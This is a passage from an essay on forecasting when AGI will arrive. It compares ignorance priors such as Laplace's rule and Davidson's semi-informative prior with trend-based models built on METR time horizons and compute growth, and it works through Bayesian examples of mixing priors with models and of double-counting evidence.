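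Kokotajlo objects that calling weak methods "the outside view" gives them the reputation of a strong one. Someone who says AGI soon is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset of past technologies or may just find the idea weird. Kokotajlo also quotes a claim that forecasters must use the outside view for an AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one, and calls this exactly backwards, since the method would work far better with many past takeoffs to study. Kokotajlo recommends replacing the term with the name of the actual method.

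A reviewer of the post replied that people misuse plenty of good concepts, and that asking what someone means would be enough. Another commenter kept the distinction because it separates reasoning based on patterns from reasoning based on mechanisms. That is useful, and close to the distinction between trend extrapolation and mechanistic models. But Kokotajlo is right that evidence for one item on the list isn't evidence for another. The M competitions support extending well-measured series and the planning fallacy supports consulting many similar cases, but neither supports dismissing a forecast because it sounds strange.

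### What scores cannot settle

None of these exercises scored an ignorance prior, because such a prior gives probabilities only for AGI's arrival, not for benchmarks or revenue, and every such prior makes a year without AGI very likely. For 2027, Laplace's rule gives AGI a chance of 1 in 72, and Davidson's central rule for calendar years gives 1 in 370. If 2027 passes without AGI, the odds between the two rules shift by about 1% in favour of Davidson's. Doubling those odds would take another 115 years without AGI, and however long AGI takes, they could never grow by more than a factor of 5.2.

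The past distinguishes these two rules much better, since the failure to build AGI from 1956 to 2026 was 58 times as probable under Davidson's rule as under Laplace's. But this isn't a fair test, because Davidson chose the first-trial probability already knowing the outcome of nearly all those years.

A bolder forecast is easier to test. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to AGI in 2027. If it doesn't arrive that year, the odds in favour of Laplace's rule over this forecaster nearly double. If it does, the odds shift towards the forecaster by a factor of 36. So a few more years of evidence could discredit or strongly confirm the most confident short timelines, while barely helping us choose between ignorance priors.

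The record for other questions is short, and its errors are not independent, because most of the misses Todd describes come from a single acceleration in AI progress. During that period, anyone who leaned towards fast progress scored well, whatever their reasoning, so a dozen missed benchmarks may count as little more than one observation. Earlier results were more mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers six years later and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament underestimated benchmark performance but overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

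The record also depends on which forecasts people remember. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five settled by September had come true. The four misses include claims that AI would write 90% of code and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions become famous by being extreme, and a hit-or-miss scorecard treats one that comes true six months late like one that never does, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Less famous people overshoot as well. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast of 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37%.

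Even a long record on short-term questions might not show whose AGI date to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100. The next batch of questions settles in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

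Another problem is that few outsiders have tested the mechanistic models. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent validation of influential models and the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Critics have found faults in the AI Futures Project's model, and John Crox reran Davidson's with newer inputs. Such work can show that a model contains a mistake or depends heavily on one number. To test whether a model forecasts well, someone would have to fix its inputs and predictions in advance and have a person with no stake in the result score the predictions.

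## When domain knowledge should override indifference

Models of AI progress have a short track record, which is a reason for caution. But an ignorance prior is also a forecast, and it has no track record at all, so it isn't the safe choice. Forecasters have to decide how good their knowledge about AI must be before they stop treating the possibilities as equally likely, and how much weight to give that knowledge.

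### The argument in steps

1. It is reasonable to treat dates equally only if the evidence favours none of them.
2. Measurements of compute, spending and AI's abilities favour some dates over others.
3. So a forecaster who has these measurements should stop treating dates equally.
4. The date also depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as the level of ability that counts as AGI.
5. The forecaster still needs a broad prior for each of those.

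If this is right, forecasters should replace ignorance priors with domain knowledge one parameter at a time. They may be justified in using a narrow range for growth in compute while keeping a very wide one for the AGI threshold.

The first premise applies to Laplace's rule too, because the rule treats years as interchangeable even though it spreads probability evenly over the yearly chance of success rather than over dates. A year in which training compute grew fivefold counts as much as any year in the 1970s. Critics of indifference can also accept the premise, since it makes symmetric evidence necessary without making it sufficient. The premise has less force against Davidson's prior, whose first-trial probability of 1/300 comes from the history of other technologies. That history still supports the estimate when years differ in relevant ways, so evidence about AI has to outweigh it.

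The second premise depends on a link between the measurements and AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is an undemonstrated assumption, and so is the step from METR's time horizons to AGI. The premise still holds, because even a modest chance of a link makes some dates more likely than others. That is a reason to change the forecast, but it doesn't establish by how much.

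Davidson says that how far evidence from current systems should move a forecast depends on how large the gap to AGI is, how quickly AI is closing it, how steady that pace will be, and how confident the forecaster is about all of this. In 2021 such evidence pointed to later dates, because AI could not write a novel, run a company or conduct scientific research. AI has since begun to speed up research at Anthropic, and such evidence now mostly points to earlier dates.

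Hardly anyone disputes the fourth step. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports Ord's argument that AI has gone from weak to nearly perfect scores on one benchmark after another, and that there may be one more layer of ability to master or ten. Still, we know the threshold is longer than a one-hour horizon, because models passed that in 2025 without becoming AGI.

The last step brings back the problem of choosing a variable. Suppose AGI needs a horizon between 100 and 100,000 hours, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, reaching 1,000 hours in mid-2028. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the threshold gives a 33% chance of AGI by then, while spreading it evenly over hours gives 0.9%.

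The two spreads conflict seriously, but the trend limits the effect on the forecast. With either spread, AGI arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2030, and the median dates are only about 14 months apart. In the earlier example, with even spreads over years and compute, the medians were more than 20 years apart. Knowing one quantity well can make ignorance about another matter much less, which is the best reason to consider each parameter separately. This benefit disappears if the trend breaks or the true threshold lies outside the assumed range.

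### Ignorance inside models

A model usually moves ignorance to a different quantity instead of removing it, as Cotra's model moved it from dates to the compute needed for AGI. This is an improvement if there is more evidence about the new quantity, or if the date depends on it less. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the first reason for its approach, arguing that benchmark results are now better evidence than the human brain about how much compute AGI requires.

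A forecaster can test how much of a model's answer still comes from ignorance by holding the measured inputs fixed and varying the guesses. In the earlier compute example, a different guess about the compute requirement lowered the estimated chance of AGI within five years from 47% to 15%.

| What the date depends on | Evidence in late 2026 | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute to about 2028 | chip sales, spending plans, a steady trend | measured rate, fairly narrow range |
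| Growth in training compute after 2030 | known limits on chips and money, no data | wide range that includes a slowdown |
| Ability at tasks a program can check | repeated measurements since 2019 | trend, with several possible rates |
| Ability at open-ended work | a few comparisons over short periods | wide range that includes slower growth |
| Threshold for AGI | rough lower limits | broad prior over orders of magnitude |
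| Whether AGI needs a new idea, and how long that takes | history of other technologies | reference classes |

A semi-informative prior fits naturally in the last row, as one part of a larger model, where it covers what we can learn least about from our knowledge of current AI.

### Davidson's conditions

Davidson distinguishes between whether a semi-informative prior applies to a project and whether it is useful. The prior applies when general background knowledge suggests neither a particular duration nor a latest possible date, and the forecaster is deeply uncertain how hard the project is. It would not apply to the next British election, which has a deadline, or to a project that closely resembles many earlier ones that all took about the same time. It could apply to the timing of a possible socialist revolution in the United States.

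Even where the prior applies, it isn't useful if it leaves out reliable and informative evidence. If Apple has announced an iPhone's release date, nobody needs a prior over that date. More commonly, people can measure what fraction of the progress towards a goal has been made and how fast it is continuing, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Other events have visible precursors. A large civilisation on Mars would give clear signs long in advance, so a prior might help to forecast when those signs will appear, but not when the civilisation will.

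AGI meets these conditions only in part. Forecasters can measure AI's progress and its rate, but not what fraction of the way to AGI it has covered, because AGI has no target number like the one in a question about transistors. The doubled pace of model improvement at Anthropic is one possible precursor. If such signs reliably came shortly before AGI, they would justify ignoring a prior that gives AGI a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in 2027. Nobody can check whether they do, because there is no earlier AGI to study.

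A known endpoint is another reason to drop the framework, because the framework's distribution has a long tail. In the earlier case with limits of 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP, raising the forecaster's confidence in the upper limit from 90% to 95% puts about half of the probability into the first order of magnitude, which is absurd. Davidson thinks a log-normal distribution might be reasonable there, as well as the log-uniform one. But few people could defend an endpoint for AGI other than the evolution anchor.

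Deep uncertainty about how hard AGI is to build has shrunk since 2021 but remains. Three people who built a forecasting model together still gave 90th percentile dates spanning 40 years for the arrival of an AI that can only code.

### Prediction and mechanism

The reliability of the evidence that an ignorance prior leaves out depends on the model used to interpret it, so forecasters need ways to test these models. The most basic test is whether a model predicts data that wasn't used to build it.

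A close fit to old data isn't enough to justify overriding indifference, because extra parameters almost always improve the fit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted METR's results with a sigmoid, a curve that rises and then levels off, which matched the data more closely than METR's exponential. The paper concedes that the comparison isn't rigorous, since its model has more parameters. It also disputes METR's view that there was no sign of a slowdown. But horizons kept growing rapidly after the paper appeared in February 2026, which is evidence against an early levelling-off.

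Simple exponentials have failed the same test. The pre-2024 growth rate in *METR Time Horizons* predicts a ninefold rise in horizons over two years, while the newer rate predicts a hundredfold rise. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, applied the test deliberately by fitting a trend only to models released before what it calls the coding-agent break and comparing the predictions with later models. It warns that this "cannot validate the future path", which is the main objection to relying on such tests. A trend that holds for two years may not hold for ten, and accurate predictions of horizons don't test an assumption about which horizon corresponds to AGI.

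A causal reason for the chosen variable helps with the first of these problems, because it indicates what would break the trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in compute has driven the rise in horizons. In its model, a horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and finding better algorithms takes experiments that also need compute. The note checks one prediction of this model within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share most of their design, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of compute than comparing models from different years.

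The danger is that a plausible mechanism can fit the data and still be wrong. In 2025 Ord suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Each model would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. This explained METR's results well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts how later analyses fitted a more flexible curve,

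P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale and κ = 1 gives a constant hazard. For the best models κ came out between 0.6 and 0.9, which seems to mean that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Ord then dropped the hypothesis.

But the falling risk may not be real either. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for a model, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easier, with a half-life of four hours. The hazard is constant within each task. Across all tasks, however, the model fails 33% of the time in the first hour and, if it gets that far, 29% in the second and 25% in the third, because it fails early on most of the hard tasks and the ones that remain are mostly easier. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes this point precise, and argues that results from a cross-section of tasks can't separate the two explanations.

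The choice of curve matters a great deal for long tasks. A constant hazard, the flexible curve with κ = 0.6 and METR's own curve can all give a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task, but on a 120-hour task they give 0.1%, 6% and 20% respectively.

### Scales, ranges and inputs

Forecasts also shouldn't depend on which reasonable scale we choose. A straight line through the best horizons of March 2025 and November 2026 reaches a working month in late 2035 on a linear scale, but in late 2027 on a logarithmic one. This particular conflict is harmless because older data rule out the linear forecast. It puts the horizon below zero before February 2025, but GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of four minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian note.

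*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises a more troubling objection, that benchmark scores may show only which model is better, not by how much. A small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, anyone can turn a straight trend line into a curve by choosing another scale, and no forecast passes the test. This is less of a problem for time horizons than for most scores, because an hour of work means something outside the benchmark. But nobody knows whether going from 10 hours to 20 is as much progress as going from 20 to 40. The sensible version of the test uses only scales that have some argument behind them and reports the range of dates they give.

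The final answer must also reflect uncertainty in the inputs. *The Customer Is the Builder* put ranges around its dates by drawing 10,000 random samples of models, but acknowledges that these ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. An omitted source of uncertainty can matter more than all the included ones. Suppose differences between models make a date uncertain by three months either way, and the unknown threshold makes it uncertain by 12. If these are independent, the total is √(3² + 12²), or 12.4 months, so reporting only the three months would make the range about four times too narrow.

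One objection is that the ranges for guessed inputs are also guesses, and that generous ones can make a model as vague as an ignorance prior. That much uncertainty is sometimes warranted, and the model may still be more useful than an equally wide ignorance prior because its dates change when compute growth slows. A more serious problem is that modelers can't assign ranges to mistakes they haven't thought of.

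A causal model also needs inputs that someone can project over the whole forecast period. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* used OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and the company's own projections to 2030. It found that a compute slowdown would delay long time horizons more than short ones, and high reliability more than low reliability.

Company projections are unreliable, though, because they are plans that OpenAI can carry out only if its revenue keeps growing, and that growth depends partly on the AI progress the model is supposed to predict. The note also assumes that AI won't set off a runaway improvement in software without extra compute, and METR's findings at Anthropic make that assumption harder to defend than it was in 2025. There are no projections for the years after 2030, so a model could pass this test for 2028 and fail it for 2040.

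### Averaging a prior and a model

Few models clearly pass or fail all of these tests, so a forecaster may prefer to mix a model with an ignorance prior.

The ignorance prior gives a 12% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The model gives 90% if the threshold for AGI is near and 30% if it is far. The forecaster thinks these equally likely, so the model's overall figure is 60%. Equal trust in the prior and the model gives

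0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 60% = 36%

Now suppose new data on AI trends arrive that were six times as probable under the model as under the prior. The odds in favour of the model go from 1:1 to 6:1, and the forecast becomes

(1/7) × 12% + (6/7) × 60% = 53%

| How much likelier the trend data are under the model | Weight on the model | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | 36% |
| 6 times | 86% | 53% |
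| 36 times | 97% | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | just under 60% |

More data of this kind cannot move the forecast past 60%, because the data are equally likely whether the threshold is near or far, so they do not change the model's even split between the two.

Evidence about the threshold can move the forecast past that limit. For example, companies might try to replace whole jobs with models that have very long horizons, and find that this works better than expected. Suppose this result is three times as probable with a near threshold as with a far one, and its probability under the ignorance prior is halfway between. The forecast would then rise from 53% to 66%. An equally strong result in favour of a far threshold would lower it to 40%. Either result would move the forecast about 13 points, while a second batch of trend data as strong as the first would add fewer than six.

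Each year that passes without AGI is also evidence against a near threshold. Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 50% if the threshold is near, and 5% if it is far or if the ignorance prior applies. If 2030 ends without AGI, the probability of a near threshold falls from 43% to 28%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 53% to 38%.

### Giving the prior something to predict

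An ignorance prior predicts only the date of AGI, so the forecaster has to add predictions about the trend before calculating the factor of six, and there is more than one way to add them.

Suppose the model gave a 60% chance that horizons would double between three and four times in a year, and they did. The forecaster might extend the prior with an even spread from no doublings to ten. That gives the result a 10% chance, and the ratio is six. But these other choices would be just as easy to defend:

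| Even spread added to the prior | Chance it gave the result | Ratio | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 doublings | 20% | 3 | 48% |
| 0 to 10 doublings | 10% | 6 | 53% |
| 0 to 20 doublings | 5% | 12 | 56% |
| Growth factors from 1 to 1,024 | 0.8% | 77 | 59% |

The vaguer the prediction added to the prior, the more the model gains by comparison, even though the model's own prediction is the same in every row. A forecaster can therefore make the model win by giving the prior a vague enough prediction.

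A fairer comparison pairs the prior with the best simple prediction available, that the existing trend continues. Someone can consistently expect horizons to keep doubling while thinking they have nothing to do with AGI. If that person also gave the result a 60% chance, the data would favour neither side and the forecast would stay at 36%. Trend data support the model as a forecast of AGI only to the extent that they test its distinctive claim, that growing abilities bring AGI closer.

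### Double counting

The increase from 36% to 53% is also unjustified if the modelers had already used the trend data to choose the model's parameters, because data used to fit a model is a weaker test of it.

Counting evidence twice has a large effect. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 12% probability that AGI will arrive by 2036, then finds evidence that is three times as likely if it will as if it won't. The probability rises to 29%. If the forecaster then reads a second report based on the same evidence and updates again, the probability rises to 55%.

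It is easy to count the same evidence twice by accident. Davidson suggests that readers who find Cotra's work on compute convincing should move from the semi-informative prior towards her probabilities. But some of Davidson's compute rules already use the lifetime and evolution anchors, so a reader who starts from the combined 8% and makes the full adjustment double-counts part of the biological evidence.

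Large investments in AI may not be independent evidence of short timelines, because the biggest investors are often the same firms that make the boldest claims about dates, as Sarma and colleagues observe. Expert opinions are not fully independent either. A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought usually reports probabilities close to the ones they reached before deferring to anyone else, to avoid "deference cascades". If every expert first moved towards the others' views and a forecaster then averaged the results, the most widely shared views would be counted several times.

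The seventy years without AGI should affect both the forecast within each hypothesis and the weight given to each hypothesis, since both are parts of a single Bayesian calculation. But lowering Laplace's 12% because people have been failing for seventy years would count the same evidence twice, because those years are already factored into the 12%.

### The far tail

Keeping some weight on a broad prior affects forecasts for late dates far more than for early ones. In the example, a weight of one seventh on the ignorance prior lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 60% to 53%. Suppose that, under the model, AGI is also certain by the end of 2060 if the threshold is near and 95% likely if it is far. The model alone then gives a 2.5% chance of no AGI by the end of 2060, while Laplace's rule gives 68%. The mixture gives 12%, nearly five times the model's figure, and the prior contributes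 more than four fifths of that 12%.

This happens because AGI should have arrived by 2060 if the model was right. If it hasn't, the model was probably wrong about something important, and the forecaster would then know much less about what was missing. Wiblin reports a similar thought from Ord that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need new conceptual breakthroughs. Nobody can predict the date of such a breakthrough from a trend in compute.

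Ord's distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to 100. The essay for Forethought defends this width partly by citing disagreement among well-informed people, since a narrow forecast implies that almost everyone who disagrees is seeing things less clearly. A forecaster who dropped the tail would also give up too early on projects that take years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps roughly 80% of its expected value.

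However, the prior's own tail is poorly determined. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that AGI takes more than 150 years of effort is 67% with one virtual success and 71% with half of one. The chance that it takes more than 10,000 years is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half of one. The number of virtual successes barely affects forecasts for this century but changes the probability of extremely late dates by a factor of four, and no evidence about AI today could show which figure is better.
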